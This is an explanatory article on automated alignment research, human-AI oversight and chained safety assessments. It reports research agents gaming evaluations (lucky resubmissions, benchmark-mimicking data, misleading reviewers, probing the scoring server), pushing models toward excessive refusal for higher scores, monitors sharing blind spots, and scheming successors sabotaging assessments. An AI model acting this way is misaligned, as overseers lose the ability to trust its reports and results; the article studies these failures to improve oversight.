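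The rows don't rank the failures by difficulty, because the models and benchmarks differ.

For each failure, the researchers held out an additional benchmark that the agents had never seen. The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten of these benchmarks. The improvement carried over when the researchers repeated the training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

They also audited the models with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge rates the worst of it from 1 to 10. The trained models did better on almost every type of failure and length of conversation. The audit is a cleaner test than the held-out benchmarks because nobody had used it to choose a method, while the benchmarks had helped to decide which of the leading methods to audit. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so the audit would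 have missed any misbehaviour that model tends to overlook.

For two of the failures, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the ranking:

| Audit rating (lower is safer) | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The benchmark score kept rising in the top half of the ranking, but the audit rating hardly changed. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to show whether the audit rating really levels off. If it does, much of the agents' later work improved the score without making the model noticeably safer.

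### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety, all of whom had published on at least one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team implemented the ideas, which covered seven of the failures, and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This took the agents 6.4 hours on average, or up to 32 hours of agent time, since five agents worked at once.

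The team doesn't consider this a direct comparison, because the researchers had only one attempt, which is a serious handicap when the score is a geometric mean. If a method lowered the result on one benchmark, a researcher scored zero, while an agent could see which benchmark it was and fix the method. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to the model's other abilities.

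The agents' result for each failure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would, on average, be about 8 points above that method's true score. Luck on that scale couldn't explain the result on jailbreaks, where the agents closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%, but it could exaggerate a narrower lead.

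The deception result depends heavily on the choice of comparison. Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. However, the agents' figure averages the best results of long searches across several runs, while the researchers' figure averages single attempts. When the summary compares the best method from each group, Claude's is only 20% better.

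Chen and colleagues also gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that current agents may not need an experienced researcher to set their direction on problems like these. The result doesn't show that agents could do without human ideas, because both groups began by reading the research literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

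### What the capability check missed

A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so the researchers rejected methods that damaged the model's other abilities. They tested each trained model on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions. A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's.

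The check uses so few questions that its intervals are wide, and according to Chen and colleagues it misses most drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed the check, although each made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. The winning method against reward hacking also lowered the model's mathematics score by 10 points.

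Any one drop could be chance, but if training had no effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The results aren't fully independent, because the runs used the same prompts and some started from the same model, but a real loss is still the most likely explanation. A later version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, removes "reliably" from the title and describes the methods as "largely preserving" general capability.

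The agents would have made the models refuse more harmless requests in exchange for higher safety scores if the researchers had let them. In two week-long runs, teams of 12 agents trained larger models against all ten categories of a safety audit at once. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the best acceptable submission scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0, but the researchers' automatic check rejected it for refusing too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. The check caught these refusals because people had expected the problem and measured it.

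### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

OpenAI's original plan was for an automated researcher to align its own successor. Chen and colleagues tried an early version of this by having Claude Sonnet 5 improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The unfinished model had received some initial training on alignment-related examples, but not most of Anthropic's production alignment training.

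Sonnet could write training data but not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit covering ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after full production training, closes 72%.

The winning solution used about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That figure compares training aimed at ten measured failures with training meant to make a model behave well in general, and Chen and colleagues warn that the finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. The 65% is also the best of more than 50 attempts on the audit that Sonnet was trying to improve, so it is probably somewhat inflated.

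Sonnet was also only slightly weaker than the model it trained. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158. The audit supplied a score, so Sonnet didn't have to judge the stronger model's behaviour by itself. The trial is therefore good evidence that a model can produce useful alignment training for a slightly stronger one when a measure of success exists. It provides little evidence about whether a much weaker model could oversee a stronger one without that measure.

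### Protecting the score from the agents

An agent that searches hard for a higher score will also find illegitimate ways to raise it. In the first study, agents exploited accidental patterns in the datasets, selected lucky runs and extracted information from the scoring server. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they fixed one weakness, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research.

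Test data from a different source didn't reliably expose the cheating either, because it contained some of the same accidental patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing discovered methods on entirely new datasets, as they did with mathematics and code.

The second study made cheating harder by having each agent submit a trained model, rather than answers to the test questions as in the first study. A separate evaluator ran the tests and returned only overall scores. The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions. The held-out data belonged to a different user account, and the operating system prevented the agents from reading it.

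Before training, an agent also had to write a short paper explaining its method, the reasons for it, the data and the settings. The system froze this write-up and later attached it to the result, so the agent couldn't see which method had worked and then make up a reason for having expected it. The write-ups also gave people a readable account of every method, including the failures. One AI monitor checked the code against the rules, and another checked that the write-up described the code accurately. The evaluator scored a method only after both monitors had approved it.

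Freezing the write-up wouldn't have prevented write-up A in the invented project, because A described the training accurately but misled readers about the results, which a frozen write-up doesn't contain. Separate scoring would have helped if the people who set the score had included the number of right answers, because readers would have seen that number fall from 60 to 45 next to the 40% headline.

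After the runs, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 searched the agents' records for cheating. Chen and colleagues report 39 confirmed cheating attempts among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same work to try to get a higher score by chance. Ten attempts involved training data made to resemble a benchmark, and eight involved misleading the reviewer; some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result.

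The true rate may be higher, because 2.4% counts only the attempts that the monitors caught. Opus 4.8 reviewed agents that also ran on Opus 4.8, so the reviewer and the agents may have shared blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, since the model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Chen and colleagues add that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could manipulate the evaluation itself.

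### The work left to people

Nearly all of this work depended on human preparation. In the first study, people chose the problem and the pair of models, built three sets of test data, and tried to remove patterns that would give the answers away. For example, they balanced right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty so that a model couldn't use a question's difficulty to guess the label. They also disqualified entries that had raised the score without solving the problem.

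In the second, people chose the ten failures and the benchmarks. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses. They excluded models that already scored above 90% on one of the benchmarks, because those had little room to improve, and models that scored below 5%, because those might lack the ability the test required. People also wrote the rules that Claude enforced during the runs.

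People therefore spent most of their effort deciding what to measure and whether a gain was real, and the agents did nearly all the work in between.

### Whether evaluation is the new bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. In its summary, Anthropic says more cautiously that this could happen, and suggests that trying a very large number of ideas might compensate for poor research taste. An agent that can easily test every idea doesn't need to identify the promising ones in advance.

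The best support comes from an experiment in the second study that tested the effect of too narrow an evaluation. The researchers scored a team of agents working to reduce prompt injection on one benchmark instead of three. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On the two benchmarks the team hadn't seen, the method closed 2% of one gap and widened the other by 12%. Three teams working on jailbreaks, each scored on a different benchmark, also made large gains on their own benchmark but almost none on average on the others. The agents were equally capable under the narrow and broad evaluations, so the quality of the evaluation determined whether their work was useful.

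The claim is convincing for failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Agents then have no score to improve. Other failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days. When training took 30 minutes, five agents tested about 150 methods in 48 hours. If observing a failure took two days, they could test only five in that time, so having a good idea of what to try first would matter again.

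Designing evaluations is also a different kind of work from improving a score. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research, and direct work on making particular systems more aligned. He considers empirical research the most obvious fit for current AI, and classes how to measure alignment as conceptual research. If he is right, the bottleneck is moving towards the work that is hardest to automate and to check. An evaluation of deception can run perfectly and still measure the wrong thing, and no further score will reveal the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues' warning about hard-to-supervise tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed, would then apply to designing the tests.

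Anthropic hopes the agents can help here too, by finding weak-to-strong methods that work across many subjects. Developers could then use those methods to train AI systems to evaluate fuzzier work, such as how well somebody has planned a research project. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which both have correct answers. Its performance on research plans is unknown, and measuring it would itself require trustworthy judgements of research plans.

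Both studies come from researchers working with Anthropic, share two authors, and use Claude to do the research. The second also uses Claude to monitor the agents and judge the audits. The teams have published their code, but no outside group appears to have replicated either study. Repeating one failure from the second study would be fairly cheap. Chen and colleagues put an agent's model fees at $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the computing for training and tests.

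## Combining human and AI judgement when each is better at different things

If people judge some parts of research better than an AI system does, and the system judges other parts better, an obvious approach is to assign each part to the better judge. Human and AI judgement show complementarity when their combination is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone.

Overseers can combine human and AI judgement by assistance or by routing. With assistance, the AI helps the person, for example by giving a critique, before the person makes the final decision. With routing, the person and the AI judge separately, and the overseers use a rule to pick one of the two verdicts. In the invented project on false answers, a reviewer who reads an AI's comments on write-up A before grading it is getting assistance. A team is routing if it collects separate grades from the reviewer and an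 AI, and uses the AI's grade whenever the AI is more than 90% confident.

### Opportunity and risk

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The questions included whether an AI agent's message to its manager was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and whether a statement about a culture was true. The team recruited 416 people online and took the most common answer among three of them as the human answer. The two main AI models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The team checked the human and AI answers against an answer key.

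| Share of all questions | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the opportunity, because choosing the human answer in those cases would correct the model's error. The 15.5% is the risk, because there the human answer would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Someone who picked a right answer whenever the human or the model had one would score 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%.

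A real routing rule captures part of the opportunity and incurs part of the risk. If it picks the human answer on a share $u$ of the opportunity and a share $v$ of the risk, its accuracy in per cent is

$$65.3 + 12.7u - 15.5v.$$

Tossing a coin makes both shares 0.5 and gives 63.9%, which is worse than using Sonnet every time. A rule with $u = 0.6$ and $v = 0.3$ would score 68.3%, 3 points better than Sonnet alone. The rule therefore has to be good at identifying which side is right, not just at detecting disagreement.

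Nobody could achieve the whole 12.7 points, because some of the opportunity is luck. About half of the questions had only two possible answers, and on these a person tossing a coin would be right half the time when Sonnet was wrong. The perfect chooser gets credit for those guesses, but no real rule could identify them. The opportunity may also be smaller on a typical task, because Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70% and rejected several on which models were already almost perfect. It was 8.9% in Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was 19 points more accurate than people on average.

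Some of the human corrections follow a pattern that luck can't explain. In one group of questions, an AI agent that trades shares receives insider tips and then reports to its manager. Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive that people judged correctly, while the reverse happened only twice. Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that people missed. To use this pattern to choose between people and Sonnet, a team would need to know in advance whether a report was honest, which is what the judges were asked to decide.

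### Shared mistakes

If human and AI errors were independent, people and Sonnet would both be wrong on 37.5% × 34.7% = 13.0% of the questions. They were both wrong on 22.0%, presumably because many questions are hard for everyone. The extra 9 points reduce the opportunity, meaning the share of questions that Sonnet gets wrong and people get right, from 21.7% to 12.7%.

Two AI models' errors overlap even more than those of people and a model. On the test questions, the correlation between errors (0 if independent, 1 if identical) was 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Always choosing the better of the two models' answers would score 74.9%, compared with 78.1–79.1% for always choosing the better of people's answers and one model's. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, even though they were slightly less accurate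 than Gemini overall. A less accurate reviewer can therefore give a more useful second opinion. Some of people's advantage may again come from guessing, because random errors also lower the correlation.

Shared mistakes do more damage when one model grades another. An AI reviewer that would have made the same error as the research system will probably approve it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' answers are after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. In its simplest form, with $c_{\text{obs}}$ as the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ as the agreement expected by chance, the measure is

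$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% of them even if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full version of $\kappa$ also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model got 51% right and the Qwen model got 41%. The bias extended beyond models from the same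 family, so choosing a reviewer from another company doesn't necessarily remove it.

Across 130 models, the more accurate ones also made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, AI reviewers will become less independent of the systems they review as people rely more on their reviews. The evidence is correlational, comes from multiple-choice tests, and covers openly available models from 2024 or earlier. The 0.60 correlation between Sonnet and Gemini suggests that the problem hasn't gone away, but it can't show whether the problem is growing.

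Differences between models also help in training. When Goel and colleagues repeated weak-to-strong experiments on 15 language tasks, the students improved most on tasks where their mistakes differed from their supervisor's. The students also correctly answered 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right but a copy of the student trained on correct labels got wrong. Random variation between training runs would produce some of these successes, but the rest must have come from the supervisor. The usual ceiling in the performance gap recovered is therefore too low when the supervisor has knowledge the student lacks, as is normally the case when a human oversees a system with uneven abilities.

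### How advice changes the person's answer

Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of assistance. Sonnet offered one group of raters up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. For another group, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

On questions that Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with Sonnet's candidates. On questions that Sonnet got right, it was 7.3 points higher with the candidates. These differences almost cancelled out, so overall accuracy only fell from 62.5% to 61.7%, which hid the advice's effect. The share of questions that humans got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%, so someone who always chose correctly between their answers would now score only 72.4%.

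Gemini's smaller questions had a similar effect. Compared with no help, they raised overall accuracy by two points to 64.5%, but lowered accuracy on the questions Gemini had got wrong from 36.2% to 21.8%. Researchers call this over-reliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong.

For example, the share-trading agent told its manager about the insider tips in one report, so the answer key classed that report as honest. All three unassisted raters agreed. The raters who saw Sonnet's candidates all called it deceptive, the answer Sonnet considered most likely, though they were less confident than the unassisted raters.

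These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies with mostly different people, and their records don't show that people were assigned at random. Small faults can also change the results a great deal. On one dataset, the team's software at first discarded 26% of the unassisted answers over their format but almost none of the Gemini-assisted ones. Correcting this removed most of Gemini's apparent benefit. On two datasets, the assistants also lacked the web search that the benchmarked models had, which made their advice worse. Still, the drop on the models' errors was large and appeared with both methods, so differences between the groups probably don't explain all of it.

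Xu and colleagues found a milder version of this. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. The advice didn't make people worse at catching errors, but it helped them little in the cases where an overseer is most needed.

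The form of the advice matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to fact-check sentences written by Gemini. They tested nine forms of assistance against an unassisted control group. On sentences where the AI checker had low confidence, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were right up to 86% of the time when the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

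Raters who saw only search results and quotations did better than unassisted raters when the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). This was the only form of assistance that helped in one case without hurting in the other. Showing raters a pair of opposing AI arguments, as in a one-turn debate, didn't cause over-reliance but didn't help either, perhaps because the text was so long that raters ignored it.

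In a later round, when raters had more experience, even the evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence reduced it. Unassisted raters from the same pool judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly in that round, up from 75.1% in the first. Advice that helps new reviewers may therefore make experienced ones less accurate.

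Splitting a question into parts can also leave out the original question. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break down conversations in which an AI assistant might be behaving suspiciously. For a conversation about gardening, it produced questions about gardening, so nobody considered whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The method did not improve results on any of the three deception datasets. A review of write-up A could fail in the same way if reviewers were asked separately about the number of training examples, the settings and the 40% figure. They would mark each one correct without being asked whether the headline misleads.

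### Why routing rarely finds the human corrections

Routing leaves the human answer unchanged, but it needs a signal that shows when to use that answer. Jain and colleagues used their AI fact-checker's confidence. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. When that share was 62% or less, people decided.

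With a 62% threshold, 280 of 1,918 sentences went to people, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% with the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people also saw the AI's search results and quotations. The researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used for the test, which may make the result look better than it is, and some of the raters who saw the evidence had practised in earlier rounds.

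Shi and colleagues couldn't reproduce this success across their eight datasets. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method, and human and AI answers. Even when they picked the routing rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. Xu and colleagues had gained 0.4 points over the AI alone, but their study was far too small to distinguish that gain from zero.

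The main problem was that confidence only weakly predicted correctness. If we pick one right and one wrong answer by Sonnet at random, the right one has the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 68% for Gemini, and 64% for the human raters when their level of agreement was used as the measure of confidence. On Xu and colleagues' deception datasets, GPT-5-mini's confidence predicted correctness no better than chance.

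Routing did help on some questions. On those that people could answer by searching the web, it reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 81.2% for Sonnet alone and 80.4% for people alone. But Gemini alone scored 89.2% on the same questions, so switching from Sonnet to Gemini would have helped more than adding people.

The routing rules did worst on the questions closest to oversight. In the datasets on deception and unsafe actions, three of the rules all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections, compared with 3–4% in the other datasets. On 39 instructions that a robot should have refused, people answered correctly but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so a rule based on the model's consistency will never send such cases to a person.

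Another option is to route questions by subject, so that each side judges what it judges best. Shi and colleagues wrote rules based on the strengths that Xu and colleagues had observed. People would judge social manipulation and everyday fraud, for example, while the AI would handle long documents and technical reasoning. A language model then used these rules to decide who should judge each question. On average, this approach scored about 1 point lower than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Strengths seen in one set of tasks did not reliably predict strengths in the next. A research organisation relies on a similar rule when it has an AI review the code and a person judge the choice of research question. It should test that rule on past projects whose flaws it already knows.

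### Who should see the AI's opinion, and when

None of the raters in these studies was reviewing a research paper. Most were laypeople who spent minutes on a question with a known answer, whereas a specialist may spend days on a paper and have firmer views to defend. The specialist may also be unable to follow a training script at all, which would make the AI's verdict harder to resist. The studies are therefore a reason to design reviews carefully, but a laboratory can't use them to predict how large the effects will be.

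Where reviewers can form their own view, they should write it down before they see the AI's. In the invented project, a reviewer would record whether the results justify using the method, read the AI's comments, and then note any change of mind and why. This gives the team an independent judgement as well as the AI's critique. Shi and colleagues didn't include this order in their own experiments, but they suggest testing it because earlier research found that making people think first reduces over-reliance.

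When reviewers can't form their own view, as with the training script, the AI should help at once, because there is no independent judgement to protect. It should offer evidence without a verdict, such as the line of code that looks wrong or a test that anyone can run. A reviewer can check a statement like "The chat model now attempts 63 questions, down from 90", but would have to take "This write-up is misleading" on trust.

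Research review also has an advantage over these experiments, because reviewers can give reasons as well as verdicts. If a person finds one flaw and an AI finds another, the team can check both instead of choosing between the reviewers. When flaws are easy to confirm, checking both comes close to the perfect chooser. It works less well when the AI produces a long list of minor complaints, as the AI reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' study did, or when whether something is a flaw is a matter of judgement.

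People should also review some of the work that the AI reviewer has confidently approved, without being told that it was approved. Suppose 5% of the approved write-ups contain a serious error and people examine 50 of them. If they catch 36.7% of the errors, as Shi and colleagues' unassisted raters did, they have a 60% chance of finding at least one. If they see the AI's approval first and catch only 20.6%, the chance falls to 40%. These catch rates come from quiz questions, so the example only illustrates how much blind review could help.

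The AI reviewer should make different mistakes from the research system, which rules out using the same model for both jobs, as Chen and colleagues partly did. A team can compare candidate reviewers on old write-ups with known flaws, and prefer the one that catches what the research system misses over the one with the highest overall score. The team would have to repeat the comparison whenever either model changed or its human reviewers became noticeably better at the work.

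## From many results to a judgement about the next model

Better reviewing leads to sounder judgements of individual studies. But a company that has trained a new model has to combine many of those judgements into a single decision about whether the model is safe to use. It can get that decision wrong even if every study it relies on is sound.

### The overall safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues call the combined judgement an overall safety assessment. It is an estimate of how likely the new model is to be safe, based on all the evidence. They use "safe" to mean that the model isn't scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A model that cheats on a coding test is misbehaving but not necessarily scheming.

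An assessment might be a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use), a risk report, or just the opinion of one person or AI system. Whatever its form, the company needs it to show a low risk and to be calibrated. If a company rated many models as 1% likely to be scheming, about one in a hundred of them should be scheming.

### Each model helps to assess its successor

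The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine treats AI development as a series of models, called Agent 0, Agent 1 and so on. People and many copies of Agent N work out how to align Agent N+1, then assess whether it is scheming. If the assessment is good enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2. The plan works only if Agent 0 isn't scheming, and its supporters hope that each model will be only slightly more capable than the last.

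At first, agents run experiments, build test environments and monitor other models, while people set the targets and put the evidence together. Later, agents also invent the concepts and metrics and write more of the assessments. By then people act like a funding body, which reads a grant's results and decides what to fund next.

Each assessment also has to cover the successor's research, because Agent N+1 might have no hidden objective and still produce work that nobody can judge well enough to assess Agent N+2.

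Small risks add up along the chain. If ten assessments each correctly put the risk of scheming at 1%, and the risks are independent, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one of the ten models is scheming. That model would help to assess the next one and could sabotage that assessment.

### A failure without sabotage

The argument that Bowkis and colleagues published in May 2026 leaves sabotage aside. It also leaves aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next model, because in that case people would at least know they had failed. It concerns agents that aren't scheming but whose research convinces everyone and is wrong. It has three premises:

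1. An overall safety assessment depends on hard-to-supervise judgements, which people tend to get wrong in the same way.
2. Some errors in those judgements will therefore pass review, whether people or AI systems made them.
3. A company may act on a wrong assessment before anyone finds the error, and may be unable to undo the result.

If all three hold, research agents have to make these judgements reliably the first time, and training them on human approval won't achieve that.

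The first premise is the easiest to defend. Testing a powerful model directly is unsafe, so researchers measure substitutes, such as answers to honesty tests or signals from inside the model. Somebody then has to judge what those measurements imply about the model's behaviour after release, how far the findings depend on one another, and whether the research has left out an important question.

The second premise shows that a failure is possible, but not how likely it is. Some errors will make a safe model look dangerous, which delays the company. The argument holds only if some errors make a dangerous model look safe and are large enough to change the decision.

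Whether the third premise holds depends on the model. Developers can withdraw and retrain a chatbot that turns out to be less honest than they thought, but they may not be able to do that with a system that can resist them.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human research also contains errors that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI research to be worse in this respect: training for approval, correlated work, unfamiliar mistakes, the volume of research, and arguments that people can't follow. There is good evidence that training for approval makes models more misleading, but the evidence about correlated work is mixed, and the other three reasons are mostly conjecture.

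Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured this effect in AI assistants. After such training, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. On one of the benchmarks, the training also substantially increased all four kinds of misleading language it measured. One was paltering, or misleading people with true statements, as write-up A did in the invented project on false answers. The experiment tested assistants rather than research agents, but developers can train both this way.

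Research agents may also make correlated errors, because they share weights, training data and training methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared up to 349 models on a single dataset and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. Agreement was higher between accurate models and between models from the same developer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models gave wrong answers to 6 of 46 difficult science questions. They were often confident in the wrong answers they shared, though the sample was very small.

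*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The outcomes create part of this correlation, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

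All three of these studies compare different models' answers to the same question, but a safety assessment combines answers to many different questions, often from copies of one model. Ali (2026) tested whether one model's answers to different questions tend to be right or wrong together, in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*. Ali detected no such pattern when each answer was drawn independently, but one appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt.

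This suggests that shared instructions and materials may matter more than shared weights, and research agents often share much of both. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, worked from one survey of the literature and extended each other's code. Their ideas became slightly less varied during the runs while their scores kept rising. The loss of variety did no harm when the aim was a higher score, but a safety assessment needs studies with different weaknesses. According to the review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), research agents also explore a narrower range of questions than people do.

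The evidence on unfamiliar mistakes consists mostly of examples. Bowkis and colleagues point out that models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues. A model under test might therefore learn something from an AI-written test through clues that no human reviewer would check. But unfamiliar mistakes can also be easy to see, and experts saw them easily when reviewing the agent-written papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

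AI systems produce a large volume of research, as OpenAI's 722 manuscripts show, and reviewers in a hurry presumably miss more. Volume also makes connections between studies harder to find, since ten papers form 45 pairs and 1,000 papers form 499,500. Even checking every pair wouldn't be enough, because three findings can depend on one another when no two of them do. If two people each toss a fair coin and a third records whether the coins match, any two of the three results are independent, but together they determine the third.

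The prediction that future alignment solutions will depend on arguments people can't follow is a conjecture about systems that don't exist yet. The nearest current example is the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a program can check. Alignment research has no program that can check most of its claims.

Any of these errors would have a larger effect if agents began designing the metrics as well as improving the scores. People invented the "performance gap recovered" metric, and agents then searched for ways to raise it. A flaw in an agent-designed metric would affect every later study that used it.

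### Ten favourable studies

Suppose a company starts with even odds that its new model is safe and has ten studies of it, all favourable. Each study had a 0.8 probability of coming out favourable if the model is safe and 0.4 if it isn't.

If the studies are independent, each one halves the odds that the model is unsafe, because 0.4/0.8 = 1/2. After ten studies the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})} = \left(\frac{0.4}{0.8}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024},$$

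which leaves about a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe.

Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same assumption, and there is a 10% chance that it is false. Bowkis and colleagues use the example of papers that all accept one theory of why AI assistants might behave like people. If the assumption is false, the studies can't tell the two kinds of model apart, so each comes out favourable with probability 0.8 either way. The odds become

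$$0.9 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} + 0.1 \approx 0.101,$$

and the chance that the model is unsafe is about 9%. That is more than 90 times the first estimate, although nobody made a mistake in any of the ten studies.

| Favourable studies | Chance the model is unsafe, if the studies are independent | With a 10% chance that a shared assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
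| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

Doubling the number of studies from 10 to 20 barely changes the result in the last column, and no number of further studies would bring it below 9.1%. Testing the assumption is far more useful. If the company could reduce the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, its existing ten studies would leave a risk of 1.1%.

Ten favourable results in a row should also make the company more suspicious of the assumption, raising the chance that it is false from 10% to 18%. An unsafe model would almost never pass ten sound studies, but if the assumption is false, the studies are flawed and an unsafe model passes them as easily as a safe one does.

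Real assessments can have this structure. For example, Chen and colleagues' audits of ten alignment failures all used the same model as both auditor and judge. The separate benchmarks for each failure provide some protection, because they don't all depend on the auditor.

Dependence between studies can also appear suddenly. Suppose many papers assume that the model can't manipulate its own training to protect its goals (gradient hacking). This may be true of Agent N but false of Agent N+1, and then the conclusions of all those papers fail together.

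### Discounting AI-written research

One commenter on Bowkis and colleagues' online summary of their paper doubts that people would be so overconfident, since people who delegate work normally trust it less than their own. The commenter expects people to know that some AI research is bad without knowing which, and so to learn only as much from millions of AI-written papers as from thousands of human ones. The main problem would then be wasted effort rather than false confidence. Someone who replied agrees that the difficulty of knowing how much to trust AI research is probably a core issue.

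Trusting each study less would help in the example. If the company cut the odds by a factor of only 1.2 for each favourable study, instead of 2, it would put the risk at 14% after ten studies, above the correct 9%. But a fixed discount on each study loses its effect as the number of studies grows. After 100 favourable studies, the company would put the risk at about one in 80 million, while the true risk would still be about 9%. To be safe, the company would have to limit how much all the studies together could change its estimate.

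### Human science has the same faults

People also share biases, copy each other's methods and work within the same theories, yet science has made enormous progress. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science, and he is optimistic about evaluating the alignment research that resembles it.

Bowkis and colleagues reply that this self-correction may come too late for a safety assessment. Finance offers an example. Before 2008, as another commenter recalls, analysts priced bundles of loans with a formula called the Gaussian copula, and they estimated the correlations it needed from a period when house prices had only risen. Each model was right for the conditions it covered, but the combined position was catastrophically wrong once prices fell. More data from the same period wouldn't have revealed the problem, and analysts learned of it only through the crash.

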